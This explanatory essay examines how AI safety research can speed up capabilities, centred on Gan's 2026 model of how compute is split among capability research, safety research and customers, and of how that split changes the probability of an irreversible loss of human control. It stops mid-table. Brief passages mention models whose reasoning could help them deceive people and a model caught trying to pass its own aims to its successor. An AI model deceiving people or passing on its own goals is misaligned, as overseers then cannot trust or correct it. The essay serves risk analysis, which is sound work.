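# When AI Safety Research Also Advances Capabilities: Modelling the Effect on Catastrophe Probability

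## Safety research, capability research and what a capability externality is

Capability research aims to make AI systems more powerful, while safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm at a given level of capability. The two overlap because a technique that makes a model easier to direct often makes it more useful as well. A capability externality is capability progress that safety research causes as a side effect. It matters most to people who think very powerful AI could cause a catastrophe because, in their view, a safety project that also speeds up AI development reduces the danger in one way and may increase it in another.

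Both kinds of research need compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres and electricity behind them. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) describes a developer with three uses for its chips. It can serve customers by running finished models to answer questions or write code, do capability research by training stronger models and testing better methods, or do safety research. A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), counts three activities as safety research: alignment, which tries to give models the aims their makers intended; interpretability, which studies a model's inner workings; and testing.

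A chip can do only one of these jobs at a time, so someone has to divide the supply. In Gan's model, a regulator called the planner does this, minimizing the probability of catastrophe within limits on how much service customers lose and how late new capabilities arrive. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its risk figures come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so its results hold only if those judgments are right. The decision already arises in practice. Gan recounts that OpenAI pledged a fifth of its secured compute to alignment in 2023, and that the AI Futures Project now proposes minimum shares for safety research.

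### How safety work makes a model more useful

Training a language model on human preferences can improve both its safety and its capabilities. People compare the model's answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they liked. The safety argument is that a model that has learned what people want should be less inclined to do things they would hate. But people also want accurate summaries and code that runs, so training on their preferences pushes the model towards general competence. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains that "users prefer smarter models". It suggests that researchers who want less of this side effect could model more lasting human values, such as friendship or knowledge, instead of preferences about tasks.

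Truthfulness is a subtler case because the word covers several things. A model becomes more truthful if it gets more facts right, if its stated confidence better matches how often it is right (calibration), or if it asserts only what it believes (honesty). Getting more facts right is ordinary capability progress, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to concentrate on calibration and honesty.

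Advances in capabilities can also affect safety. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of data, makes models more accurate and also improves several measures of robustness. An agent that understands the world better can do more and may also cause fewer accidents. But greater capability does not reliably improve safety. The AI Safety Book textbook page *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models whose stronger reasoning helps them avoid harmful answers but might also help them deceive people.

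### Improving safety and improving the balance

The term goes back at least to Hendrycks and Mazeika, who wrote "capabilities externalities". They introduce it by comparing three models. Models B and C both score higher than model A on some measure of safety, and only C is more capable than A. A researcher who reported only the safety scores could present B and C as equal successes. But greater capability can help or harm, so nobody can tell from C's safety score whether C is safer overall.

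Hendrycks and Mazeika therefore distinguish between improving safety and improving the balance of safety to capabilities. Suppose a model gets better at spotting unusual inputs only because it became more capable overall. The next generation of models would have brought the same gain without any safety research. They want safety research to add something beyond what would have happened anyway, and they ask researchers to measure a method's effect on general capability alongside its effect on safety.

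Some researchers object that certain safety problems appear only in capable systems, so somebody has to build those systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika answer that many neglected safety problems can be studied without building such systems, and that safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to supply the capabilities. This seems roughly right as advice to an individual researcher, whose restraint barely changes what the field produces. It is less useful to a planner who divides all the compute, because there is no rest of the field to wait for and every capability gain results from the planner's own allocation.

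The idea predates the term. In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development in *Existential Risks*. He argued that society should slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the hazards of others. In biotechnology, that means having vaccines, sensors and protective gear before biological weapons spread. He thought bans on commercially attractive technologies would not fully hold, and that policy had a better chance of changing the order in which technologies arrive. He called an advance neutral from a security perspective if it helped attack and defence equally, unless a responsible country made it.

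Model C looks much like one of Bostrom's neutral advances, but a funder cannot pick out its beneficial half as easily. A government can pay for a vaccine laboratory without paying for a weapons laboratory, whereas a developer that trains a model on human preferences makes it both better behaved and more competent in the same training run. Which technologies count as dangerous is also a matter of judgment. Bostrom's 2002 essay lists superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, on the grounds that it would help with other risks and that its own dangers have to be faced at some point anyway.

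### Separability, joint production and externalities

Safety and capability progress are separable if compute given to one leaves the other's progress unchanged. If a planner moves chips from capability research to safety research, capability progress slows even in the separable case, because capability research has fewer chips. But the safety research done on those chips has no further effect on capability progress.

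Suppose the extra safety compute comes entirely from customers and capability research keeps its share. If progress is separable, every new capability arrives on the date it would have arrived anyway. If safety research also advances capability, new capabilities arrive earlier. Now suppose the compute comes out of capability research instead. If progress is separable, the planner gets the full delay that the cut implies. If safety research also advances capability, it makes up part of the lost progress and the delay is shorter. The spillover coefficient measures how far a case departs from separability by comparing the capability progress from a unit of safety compute with that from a unit of capability compute.

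Gan's baseline model relies heavily on the assumption of separability, which means that an allocation's effect on capability dates and customer services does not depend on how productive safety research turns out to be. The planner can therefore know these effects before knowing how much protection the allocation provides. If safety research also advances capability, the planner can no longer work out these effects without knowing how much it advances capability.

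Budget labels are not enough to determine which case applies, because safety research and capability research are both defined by their purpose, while the side effect depends on what the work does. Gan notes that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from serving customers, but distinguishing safety research from capability research is harder.

Economists would hesitate to use the word "externality" here, because they use it for a cost or benefit that falls on somebody other than the person deciding, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. A planner who cares about the total probability of catastrophe already counts it against safety research if that research makes dangerous systems arrive sooner. This is joint production, in which one activity yields two outputs. Sheep, for example, yield both wool and mutton, and a farmer considers both when deciding how many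 to keep.

The side effect becomes a true externality when whoever makes the decision does not bear all of the harm. A company that runs a safety project gains a more useful product, while most of any added danger falls on people outside the company. The company has some stake in avoiding catastrophe, so it may not ignore the danger, but it has reason to give it too little weight. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a related conclusion about developers racing to build artificial general intelligence. In its model, the risk depends on technical facts and also on market structure and institutions, which shape how developers split resources between speed and safety. AI safety writing uses "capability externality" for the side effect whether or not the decision-maker bears all of the harm.

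### From hazard to the probability of catastrophe

To judge whether catastrophe has become more or less likely, modellers use a hazard, which is the chance per month that catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A planner cannot make that judgement from a safety-to-capability ratio built from benchmark scores. In Gan's papers, the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

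Hazards add up over time, and their sum is the cumulative hazard, H. Gan gives a simple case: a hazard of 0.01 a month, kept up for a year, makes H = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe over the year is then

P = 1 − e^(−H) = 1 − e^(−0.12),

or about 11 percent. The formula comes from multiplying chances of survival. Over a very short interval the chance of getting through is one minus the hazard times the length of the interval, and the product of all those chances is e^(−H). The result is a little below 12 percent because December's hazard only matters if the world got through November.

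The formula can also be used to find H from P. If P is 75 percent, then e^(−H) = 0.25, so H = ln 4, about 1.386. A cumulative hazard can exceed 1 because it is a running total, not a probability. Gan takes the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. It applies to an 18-month takeoff period, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. Spread evenly over those months, the hazard would be about 0.077 a month, though Gan places most of it late in the period.

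The same proportional change in H changes the probability of catastrophe by different amounts, depending on the starting probability. Halving H lowers a 75 percent probability to 50 percent, a drop of 25 percentage points. Gan also considers a world where the starting probability is 25 percent. Halving H there lowers it to about 13 percent, a drop of less than 12 points. Any figure for the harm done by a capability externality therefore depends heavily on how dangerous the modeller assumed AI to be at the outset.

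### State risk and step risk

Hazard has two parts, state risk and step risk, which Gan explains with a mountain climb. A climber faces some danger from storms or thin air every day spent high on the mountain, even while sitting in a tent. Climbing each stretch of rock adds some danger too, whether it takes an hour or an afternoon. For AI, state risk accrues per month spent at a given level of capability, because a model in use has new chances every month to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk accrues per unit of capability gained, because it comes from training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows.

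The distinction between state and step risk seems to originate with Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to the EA Forum wiki entry *State vs. step risk*, which also notes a few earlier mentions. The entry gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a step risk. Gan instead assumes in the baseline that half of the full-speed hazard is state risk. This assumption matters because only state risk depends directly on how fast development goes.

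An invented example shows why speed matters. Suppose AI has to pass through a range of capability with a state risk of 0.02 a month and a total step risk of 0.12. If the passage takes six months, H = 6 × 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.24, and the probability of catastrophe is about 21 percent. If it takes three months, H = 3 × 0.02 + 0.12 = 0.18, and the probability is about 16 percent, so going faster is safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) makes this argument about technology in general, because acceleration cuts the time spent at each level. The 2025 version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that standing still is not safe if a risky technology already exists.

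So a capability externality is not harmful by definition. The example leaves out safety knowledge, which in Gan's model builds up over time and scales down both kinds of hazard. The six-month passage gives researchers three more months to learn. If what they learn cuts the hazard over the whole passage by a third, H for the slow route falls from 0.24 to 0.16, and the slow route becomes the safer one, with about a 15 percent probability of catastrophe. The two routes are equally safe if the cut is one quarter. If the cut is smaller, the capability progress that comes with safety work would make this passage less dangerous.

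## How one stock of compute sets the pace of capability

The invented example took passages of six months and three months as given. In fact, a planner sets the duration indirectly, by choosing how many chips go to capability research. Any account of capability externalities therefore needs an equation that turns compute into progress. The most detailed one so far seems to be in Gan's working paper.

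Gan is the paper's only author. Anthropic's AI system Claude derived and checked the algebra, wrote the calibration and simulation code and edited the draft, all under Gan's direction. Gan checked the output and takes responsibility for it. Separate numerical methods reproduce the main results closely, which gives some reassurance about the arithmetic but doesn't support the assumptions about danger. Most of those assumptions come from a worked example in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post on how the United States could slow its AI companies. The post's writers say they are highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard it will be to align, and they offer their figures "for the sake of example".

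### A growing stock with three uses

Write K for the compute stock, and x, s and i for the shares that go to capability research, safety research and customers. Together they make up the whole stock:

x + s + i = 1.

Under the allocation that Gan calls full speed, capability research gets 50 percent of the compute, safety research 5 percent and customers 45 percent. The stock doubles every six months, so a constant share is a growing amount of compute. After 18 months the stock is eight times as large, and the 5 percent for safety research is nearly as much compute as customers had at the start.

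Six months is a fast doubling time. It matches the growth in Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure, which by Gan's account quadrupled from $1.39 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $5.56 billion in the same quarter of 2026. But Anthropic was among the fastest-growing developers that year, and spending doesn't directly measure the amount of compute. The leading developers may also be unable to sustain that pace. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share of the world's working AI compute at 10 to 15 percent at the end of 2025, and the combined share of all the best-funded developers at probably less than half. These companies have grown faster than the world total by taking a larger share of it. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only about as fast as factories produce chips.

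### The pace equation

Gan measures capability with an index, F. It runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. The pace of progress is

dF/dt = φ(F) (xK)^ε.

The product xK is the compute available to capability research. The exponent ε is an elasticity, which sets how strongly the pace responds to that compute. Gan uses ε = 1/2, so the pace rises with the square root of research compute. A developer needs four times the chips to go twice as fast, and one that halves its research share keeps 1/√2, or about 71 percent, of its former pace. One plausible reason for these diminishing returns is that researchers run their most promising experiments first, so extra chips go to less promising ones.

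The other factor, φ(F), represents recursive improvement, in which AI models help build their successors. A better model makes research faster with the same number of chips. Gan assumes that research is ten times as fast at the end of the takeoff period as at the beginning for the same compute, and sets the overall level of φ so that takeoff at full speed takes 18 months.

Together, the two factors make progress very uneven. Compute grows eightfold over the takeoff period, which multiplies research speed by √8, or about 2.8. Better models multiply it by another ten, for a total increase of about 28 times. In the companion paper on risk ceilings, Gan calculates that the developer takes about 15 months to cover the lower half of the capability range and only about three months to cover the upper half.

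Nobody has measured φ, so the tenfold figure is an assumption. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some evidence that models are getting better at the work involved. On one benchmark, AI systems reproduced results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Anthropic adds that public benchmarks cannot measure how much AI is speeding up AI development itself, which is what φ describes.

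### Halving the research share

Suppose the planner halves the research share, from 50 to 25 percent, and keeps it there. To find the new completion date, divide the pace equation by φ(F):

dF/φ(F) = (xK)^ε dt.

The left side depends only on how far capability has come, and the right side adds up research effort over time. So a developer must put in the same total effort to reach the end of the takeoff period, however long that takes. Gan calls this the research clock.

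With ε = 1/2 and compute doubling every six months, the rate of research effort doubles every twelve. On a convenient scale, the effort that full speed puts in over 18 months is

2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83.

A developer with half the research share puts in effort at 1/√2 of the full-speed rate, so it finishes at the month t for which

(1/√2) × (2^(t/12) − 1) ≈ 1.83.

That gives 2^(t/12) ≈ 3.59, and t ≈ 22.1. Halving the research share delays completion by 4.1 months.

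If compute did not grow, the same cut would cause a delay of 7.5 months, because the takeoff period would last √2 times as long. Growth shortens the delay because the slowed developer does its leftover work late, when more compute is available. At month 18 it has put in 71 percent of the effort it needs. It is then working about 1.6 times as fast as its average up to that point, and still speeding up, so the remaining 29 percent goes quickly. If compute doubled only once a year and takeoff at full speed still took 18 months, the same formula gives a delay of about 5.4 months.

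The tenfold assumption about φ doesn't affect these delays. If research became three or thirty times as fast over the takeoff period instead, halving the research share would still add 4.1 months, provided that takeoff at full speed still took 18 months. The delay depends on ε and on how fast compute grows.

Near Gan's baseline, each percentage point of compute that the planner takes from capability research delays completion by only about 0.11 months, or a little over three days. The delay is shorter if safety research also advances capability.

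### What limits the planner

A planner who cared only about preventing catastrophe might take nearly all the compute away from customers or nearly stop capability research, so Gan sets two limits that rule this out.

The service budget lets the planner give up at most 11.5 percent of the services that customers would get at full speed during the takeoff period, or about 2.1 months' worth at the average rate. Gan values these services at the square root of the compute customers get, multiplied by the quality of the model, which rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, each further cut in compute hurts customers more than the one before.

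The budget translates directly into chips. If capability research keeps its half and customers get a constant share i in place of their 45 percent, the fraction of services they lose is

1 − √(i/0.45).

Setting this to 0.115 gives i ≈ 0.352. The customers' share of compute drops to about 35 percent, and the share for safety research can rise from 5 percent to nearly 15 percent. The 11.5 percent is a policy choice, not an estimate of what customers would tolerate, and how large it looks depends on what it is compared with. Because compute keeps growing, the same sacrifice is less than 0.4 percent of the services customers would receive over five years.

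The other limit is a deadline, which requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months after its full-speed date. The number comes from the AI Futures Project, which estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped. It puts the American lead at only four to eight months, but thinks catching up would take longer because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods, and a halt would reduce that progress too. Gan applies the deadline at every level of capability because a rival could overtake a stalled developer at any of them. The model represents the rival only through this fixed deadline, so the rival does not respond to what the planner does.

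In practice, the service budget is a much tighter limit than the deadline. Halving the research share stays well within the deadline. But suppose the planner moves compute from capability research to safety research and leaves customers at 45 percent, and that customers could never use more than that. Customers still lose some benefit because slower development means better models reach them later. Moving just over nine percentage points uses up the entire 11.5 percent service budget and delays completion by only 1.2 months. Even with a budget six times as large, no delay in Gan's main results exceeds 5.5 months.

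### What happens to the freed compute

When the takeoff period ends, capability research is no longer needed, which frees half of all compute. How much customers lose by waiting until then depends on how the developer can use the freed chips.

Gan considers two cases. Under full redeployment, the developer can immediately give customers all of the freed compute, raising their share from 45 percent to 95 percent. Under no redeployment, customers can still use only 45 percent. Anthropic's registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public, contains support for both. Gan quotes Anthropic as describing its compute as "a single, fungible pool" and stating that demand has historically exceeded capacity, which points towards full redeployment. But Anthropic also warns investors that its infrastructure could end up poorly suited to its needs, which could happen to clusters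 designed for training once training stops.

Take the planner who has spent the service budget and left customers with 35.2 percent. Under full redeployment, completion raises the value of their services by

√(0.95/0.352) − 1 ≈ 64 percent.

Under no redeployment, it raises the value by √(0.45/0.352) − 1, or about 13 percent. A month's delay therefore loses far more value under full redeployment. Gan compares how much cumulative hazard the planner removes per unit of service lost, and finds that taking extra safety compute from capability research sacrifices less service than taking it from customers only if this jump is below 34 percent. So at the baseline budget, customers should give up compute for the extra safety research under full redeployment, and capability research should contribute under no redeployment.

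If customers take up the freed compute gradually, over 6 to 24 months after completion, delay loses more value than in either of these two cases, even full redeployment, because a late finish holds up every stage of an expansion whose value keeps growing.

### How laboratories divide their compute

The 50, 5 and 45 percent shares are assumptions, but they can be compared with what developers do. Gan collects several figures, all for shares of compute spending.

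| Developer | Period | Share | What the share covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about 75% | research and development |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about 50% | research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | about 60% | research and development |
| Anthropic | 2025 | at least 62% | everything except paying customers |
| Anthropic | first half of 2026 | at least 73% | everything except paying customers |

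Gan takes the 2025 figure for OpenAI from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, which estimates the compute that five leading developers use for research, training and inference. The two bounds for Anthropic come from Anthropic's registration statement. These bounds include free users and the company's own use of its models, so the research share could be a good deal lower.

Gan's 50 percent is at the low end of this range, and the choice affects the result because taking one percentage point of compute from capability research slows it less when it has a larger share. Above a research share of about 64 percent, capability research is the better source of safety compute even under full redeployment, and below about 42 percent, compute serving customers is the better source even with no redeployment. Anthropic's 73 percent for 2026 is above the higher threshold, so Gan concludes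 that, given those accounts, extra safety compute should come out of capability research. That seems plausible, but it fails if free users and internal use take up more than about nine points of the 73. The shares also moved by ten points or more within a year, while Gan holds the full-speed shares fixed throughout the takeoff period.

There is much less evidence on safety research. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety in one week of 2026, based on best-effort labels for the work. This figure is not directly comparable to Gan's 5 percent, which is a share of all compute. As a share of research compute (safety and capability together), Gan's figure is 5/55, or about 9 percent, so Anthropic's estimate is roughly two thirds of it. One week at one company cannot establish a general rate, but it gives no reason to think that Gan understates how much compute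 developers already use for safety.

### How strongly progress depends on compute

The elasticity is harder to check than the shares. Gan assumes ε = 1/2 and tests other values. Below about 0.31, taking safety compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, whatever customers can use, while above about 0.85 taking it from customers sacrifices less in either redeployment case. The result depends on ε because ε determines how much delay a cut in research compute causes. By the formula used above, halving the research share delays completion by about 2.9 months if ε is 0.3 and about 5.4 months if ε is 1.

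When people do most of a developer's research, there is a good argument for a value below 1. Progress needs both researchers and chips, so a company that doubles its chips without hiring anyone should expect less than twice the progress. The argument weakens as AI systems take over the research, because compute then supplies the researchers as well as their experiments. Anthropic has described a future in which models fully improve themselves, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code* reports that available compute would then almost entirely set the pace of progress.

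This leaves the value of ε open, because progress can depend on compute alone and still have diminishing returns to it. Gan's equation already includes only compute and the quality of the current model, with no term for human labour, and it fits Anthropic's scenario equally well whether ε is 0.3 or 1. The scenario is also a forecast about a later stage of AI development, not a measurement.

The equation may overstate how much a very deep cut in research compute slows a developer down. It gives no progress at all when the research share, x, is 0. But the AI Futures Project thinks that if a government made companies spend all their compute on serving customers, people would still find ways to run models more efficiently, and companies might stockpile training data beforehand. For a cut of a few percentage points, this probably matters little.

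### Compute built up during a pause

A pause differs from a lasting cut in the research share because compute keeps growing while capability research is paused. Suppose a developer does no capability research for the first year of the takeoff period, while its stock of compute quadruples. Gan shows that the developer can then repeat the full-speed path, exactly 12 months late, with one eighth of its compute instead of one half. The planner can put the three eighths this frees into safety research or give them to customers.

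If the developer goes back to using half its compute for capability research, its research effort restarts at twice the original rate. By the research-clock formula, the developer finishes at month 23.2, about 11 months after the restart instead of 18. The 12-month pause therefore delays completion by only 5.2 months. The pause still uses up the planner's entire deadline, because the lowest levels of capability arrive a full year late.

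The chips can serve customers throughout the pause, while the capacity that the developer can later switch to capability research grows. How much it grows depends on whether companies keep buying chips. Gan assumes that they do, whatever the planner decides. This is reasonable for a year or so, since Anthropic says it buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well in advance. Over a longer pause, a developer with no use for more chips would presumably order fewer.

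Whether the faster restart is good or bad depends on who controls it. Gan points out that an early pause can reduce hazard even if nobody learns anything during it, because the developer afterwards spends less time at each dangerous level of capability and so incurs less state risk. The AI Futures Project worries that if countries agree to hold back AI development for years and the agreement then collapses, no planner will be left to control the restart, and the accumulated compute could produce a very fast takeoff. To address this, it proposed a mechanism it calls mutually assured compute destruction. It considers the problem less important for a pause within one country, which could last only about a year.

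Gan's calibration leaves out this build-up. The AI Futures Project judged that a regime of outside risk assessors with a cap on risk could reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent. To model this judgment, Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff period, during which compute stops growing and safety research continues at its usual share. Gan then chooses the productivity of safety research so that the pause lowers the probability to 40 percent. If compute had kept growing during the pause, reaching 40 percent would generally have required a different productivity.

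## How safety compute lowers catastrophe probability when it does not advance capability

If safety research has no effect on capability, extra safety compute can only reduce the danger. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, uses about the simplest model of this kind. An economy faces a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction from AI ten years from now, and spending can remove at most half of it. Each year's worth of GDP spent on mitigation halves the removable part, so after n years' worth the risk is

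1% × (1/2 + 1/2 × 2^(−n)).

At these values, Jones finds it best to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for the ten years. That makes n about 1.6 and leaves a risk of about 0.67 percent. AI arrives on the same date whatever the economy spends.

In Gan's baseline, too, safety research does not change when capabilities arrive. But danger builds up month by month, so the timing of safety research matters as well as the amount.

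### How safety knowledge builds up

Gan treats what safety researchers have learned as a stock, S, which starts at zero and grows at the rate

dS/dt = σ(F) y(s).

Safety productivity, σ(F), is the knowledge that a month of research adds at capability F when safety research has its full-speed share of 5 percent. In the baseline it is the same at every capability level. The learning multiplier, y(s), adjusts the rate for other shares:

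y(s) = 1/2 + (1/2)(s/s₀)^(1/2), with s₀ = 5 percent.

The constant half represents learning that needs no dedicated compute, such as what a developer learns by studying models it has already deployed. The other half has diminishing returns to compute. Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and giving safety research all the compute would make learning about 2.7 times as fast as it is at 5 percent.

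Knowledge then scales down the hazard:

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) dF/dt] e^(−S).

Here h(F) is state risk per month, and k(F) is step risk per unit of capability gained. Multiplying k(F) by the monthly pace of progress converts it to risk per month. Adding ln 2, or about 0.69, to S halves all later hazard. The unit of S is unusual because it measures research by the hazard it removes, and Gan's companion paper acknowledges that nobody has measured safety research this way.

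The baseline makes two optimistic assumptions about safety research. The first is that enough knowledge can bring the hazard arbitrarily close to zero, whereas half the risk in Jones's baseline cannot be removed. The second is that a lesson learned from an early model protects equally well against a much stronger one. Gan finds that if early knowledge lost half its protective effect by the end of the takeoff period, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 87 percent instead of 75 percent.

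### Fitting the productivity of safety research

Gan works out σ backwards, from the assumption that a 12-month pause before takeoff would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Safety knowledge rises by 12σ during the pause and then protects the developer through the whole takeoff period. The cut takes cumulative hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, so σ has to satisfy

(h(0)/σ)(1 − e^(−12σ)) + 1.386 e^(−12σ) = 0.511.

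The first term is the state risk of the pause, which is only about 0.018 because AI is at its least dangerous then. The second term is the hazard of the takeoff period after a year of extra learning. Solving for σ gives about 0.086 a month, so safety research at its usual share halves the hazard about every eight months.

This figure is probably too high, even for someone who accepts the 40 percent. The AI Futures Project meant the 40 percent for a regime of outside risk assessors. Such a regime would give researchers time, but it would also push companies to withdraw a model caught trying to pass its own aims to its successor, to choose safer but more expensive designs, and to pay for close monitoring. Gan credits the whole reduction to twelve months of ordinary safety research, and acknowledges that this choice makes the research productive.

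The value of σ depends on how far the pause is assumed to lower the probability of catastrophe. If the pause lowered it only to 50 percent, σ would be 0.060, and if it lowered it to 30 percent, σ would be 0.117. The results are sensitive to σ. If σ were half of Gan's value and AI were just as dangerous before any protection, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be about 94 percent, and nearly tripling the safety share would lower it only to about 88 percent.

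### What extra safety compute achieves

Suppose the planner leaves capability research at 50 percent of compute and moves compute from customers to safety research until the service budget runs out. The safety share rises from 5 to 14.77 percent, learning speeds up by 36 percent, and every capability still arrives on its original date. Gan finds that the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57.68 percent. Nearly tripling safety compute therefore cuts cumulative hazard by about 38 percent.

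Returns keep diminishing from there. Three times the service budget would lower the probability to about 41 percent, and six times would lower it to about 31 percent. At six times, customers would have only about 4 percent of the compute.

Spending the safety compute early lowers the probability of catastrophe further for the same loss to customers. The best plan that changes the shares once gives safety research 25.8 percent of compute for about the first twelve months and 5 percent after that, which lowers the probability to 52.14 percent. By month 12, this plan has raised S by 0.66 more than full speed would have, while a constant share of 14.77 percent adds only 0.56 by month 18. The extra knowledge is in place before the most dangerous period. Three quarters of the hazard falls in the upper half of the capability range, which the developer crosses in only the last three months.

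Customers also lose less by giving up compute early. The first twelve months make up two thirds of the takeoff period, but customers receive only about 43 percent of the period's services in that time, because the stock of compute is still small and the models are still weak.

With twelve steps instead of two, the best plan puts more than a third of all compute into safety research at first. It lowers that share at every step until the share returns to 5 percent halfway up the capability range, around month 15. This brings the probability of catastrophe to 51.01 percent, about one percentage point lower than under the two-stage plan, so most of the gain comes from starting early.

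Gan repeats the exercise for a world in which full speed carries a 25 percent probability of catastrophe.

| Allocation | Probability, starting from 75% | Probability, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed, 5% to safety research | 75% | 25% |
| 14.77% to safety research throughout | 57.68% | 16.34% |
| Twelve steps, most safety compute early | 51.01% | 13.76% |

Gan assumes that the 12-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 25 percent to about 10 percent, which is the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard as before. σ is therefore unchanged, and each allocation removes the same fraction of the hazard in both worlds. The early plan removes nearly half of the hazard, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 24 percentage points in the more dangerous world and 11 in the less dangerous one.

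All these figures assume that the danger ends with the takeoff period, because a very capable AI still under human control could help align its successors. If state risk instead continued at its final level, declining only as researchers kept learning, the probability of catastrophe at full speed would be 99.98 percent. Raising the safety share to 14.5 percent would lower it only to 99.25 percent.

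### Whether safety research should wait for better models

One objection to early spending is that better models should make better safety researchers. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is worth more late in the takeoff period, partly because smarter AIs can help with alignment and governance. Gan's companion paper makes a similar point and adds that later findings have less time to become outdated before the period ends. In the baseline, better models make capability research ten times as fast for the same compute but don't help safety research at all, which seems hard to defend.

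The case for early spending is still fairly robust, though. Gan derives a condition for the best ratio of safety compute to customer compute. If the planner can adjust both, the ratio falls throughout the takeoff period unless safety productivity rises more than 3.16-fold, and even a rise that large may not be enough. If safety productivity rose tenfold, matching capability research, the ratio would still not start rising at any date, provided that hazard arrived as it does at full speed. Late in the period, little hazard remains for safety research to protect against, and each point of compute is worth much more to customers.

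This is compatible with the AI Futures Project's view about when to slow capability research, because the planner could give safety research most of its extra compute early and still prefer any delay to come late. But in Gan's calculations, the best time to cut capability research is also at the start, because an early cut delays every later level and prolongs exposure only at levels where state risk is low.

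### Why faster progress can raise or lower the risk

So far we have held fixed the dates when AI capabilities arrive. Safety research that also advances capabilities brings those dates forward, and how this affects the probability of catastrophe depends on whether faster progress is dangerous.

Faster progress leaves researchers less time to learn but shortens exposure to state risk, as in the invented example of a three-month and a six-month passage. To weigh the two effects, write t(F) for the date when capability F arrives, u(F) for the pace of progress there, and a = σ y(s) for the knowledge gained each month. The hazard met at that level, per unit of capability, is

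[h(F)/u(F) + k(F)] e^(−a t(F)).

Suppose the capability research share, x, rises slightly while the safety share stays the same. The date t(F) moves earlier, which increases the exponential factor. The pace u(F) rises, which reduces the state-risk term. The step risk, k(F), does not depend on the pace.

Gan adds up both effects over the whole capability range, starting from the allocation with 14.77 percent in safety research. The loss of knowledge contributes 1.002 and the shorter exposure takes away 0.183, so the effect of the research share on cumulative hazard is

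H_x = 1.002 − 0.183 = 0.819.

This rate is positive, so faster progress raises the risk. It is per whole unit of compute share, so moving one percentage point of compute from customers to capability research raises cumulative hazard by about 0.008 and the probability of catastrophe by about a third of a percentage point. The rate for safety research is H_s = −3.285, so moving one percentage point of compute from customers to safety research lowers the probability by about 1.4 percentage points.

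H_x is positive only if safety research is productive enough. At a tenth of baseline productivity, the loss of knowledge adds 0.555 to H_x and the shorter exposure subtracts 0.900, so H_x is −0.345 and faster progress makes catastrophe less likely. The sign changes at 16.3 percent of baseline productivity, where safety research at its usual share would need about four years to halve the hazard. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute into it from capability research would increase the risk, because the developer would spend longer at each dangerous level.

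Gan's σ would therefore have to be about six times too high for the sign to change. An error that large is quite possible, because σ rests on one assumed judgment. The overall danger of AI doesn't affect the sign, because doubling both h and k doubles both effects.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell are more favourable to fast progress. They conclude that the rate of technological growth with the lowest cumulative risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". They argue, as in Gan's calculation, that faster progress shortens exposure to risk. They also think progress increases protection, because it speeds up technical solutions and makes society richer, and so willing to give up more consumption for safety. In Gan's baseline, safety knowledge depends on the months that pass and the share of compute, so faster capability growth does not speed it up.

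Gan disagrees with Aschenbrenner and Trammell largely about where protection comes from. If researchers mostly learn about safety by studying stronger models, or by using them as assistants, a fast developer loses little protection and may gain some. If safety research mostly needs time, Gan's conclusion looks more plausible. They also consider different kinds of acceleration. The 2024 version of Aschenbrenner and Trammell's paper considers sector-neutral acceleration, which speeds up every technology alike, while extra compute for capability research speeds up the dangerous technology in particular.

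Both treatments can allow for step risk, but Gan's version of it may be too mild. 2PM's blog post *Strategy* (2026) quotes a relevant passage from Aschenbrenner and Trammell's later version. If acceleration only moves risky experiments earlier, their total risk is unchanged, as Gan assumes. But if the hazard rises more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation, faster growth adds step risk. The safest growth rate is then finite, though still above zero as long as there is any state risk. The AI Futures Project seems to mean something similar when it warns that going too quickly is riskier late in the takeoff period. If the hazard does rise this way, faster progress is more dangerous than H_x = 0.819 implies.

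### Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

The same two rates show which source of safety compute removes more hazard. Compute taken from customers changes cumulative hazard at the rate H_s, or −3.285. Compute taken from capability research changes it at the rate

H_s − H_x = −3.285 − 0.819 = −4.104,

which is a 25 percent larger reduction, because slower progress gives researchers more time before each level arrives.

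But the delay also reduces the services customers get, by an amount that depends on redeployment. The table converts Gan's figures into the effect of moving one percentage point of compute. It gives the loss as a share of all the services customers would get during a full-speed takeoff period.

| Source of the safety compute | Cumulative hazard removed | Services lost | Hazard removed per 1% of services |
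|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 1.26% | 0.026 |
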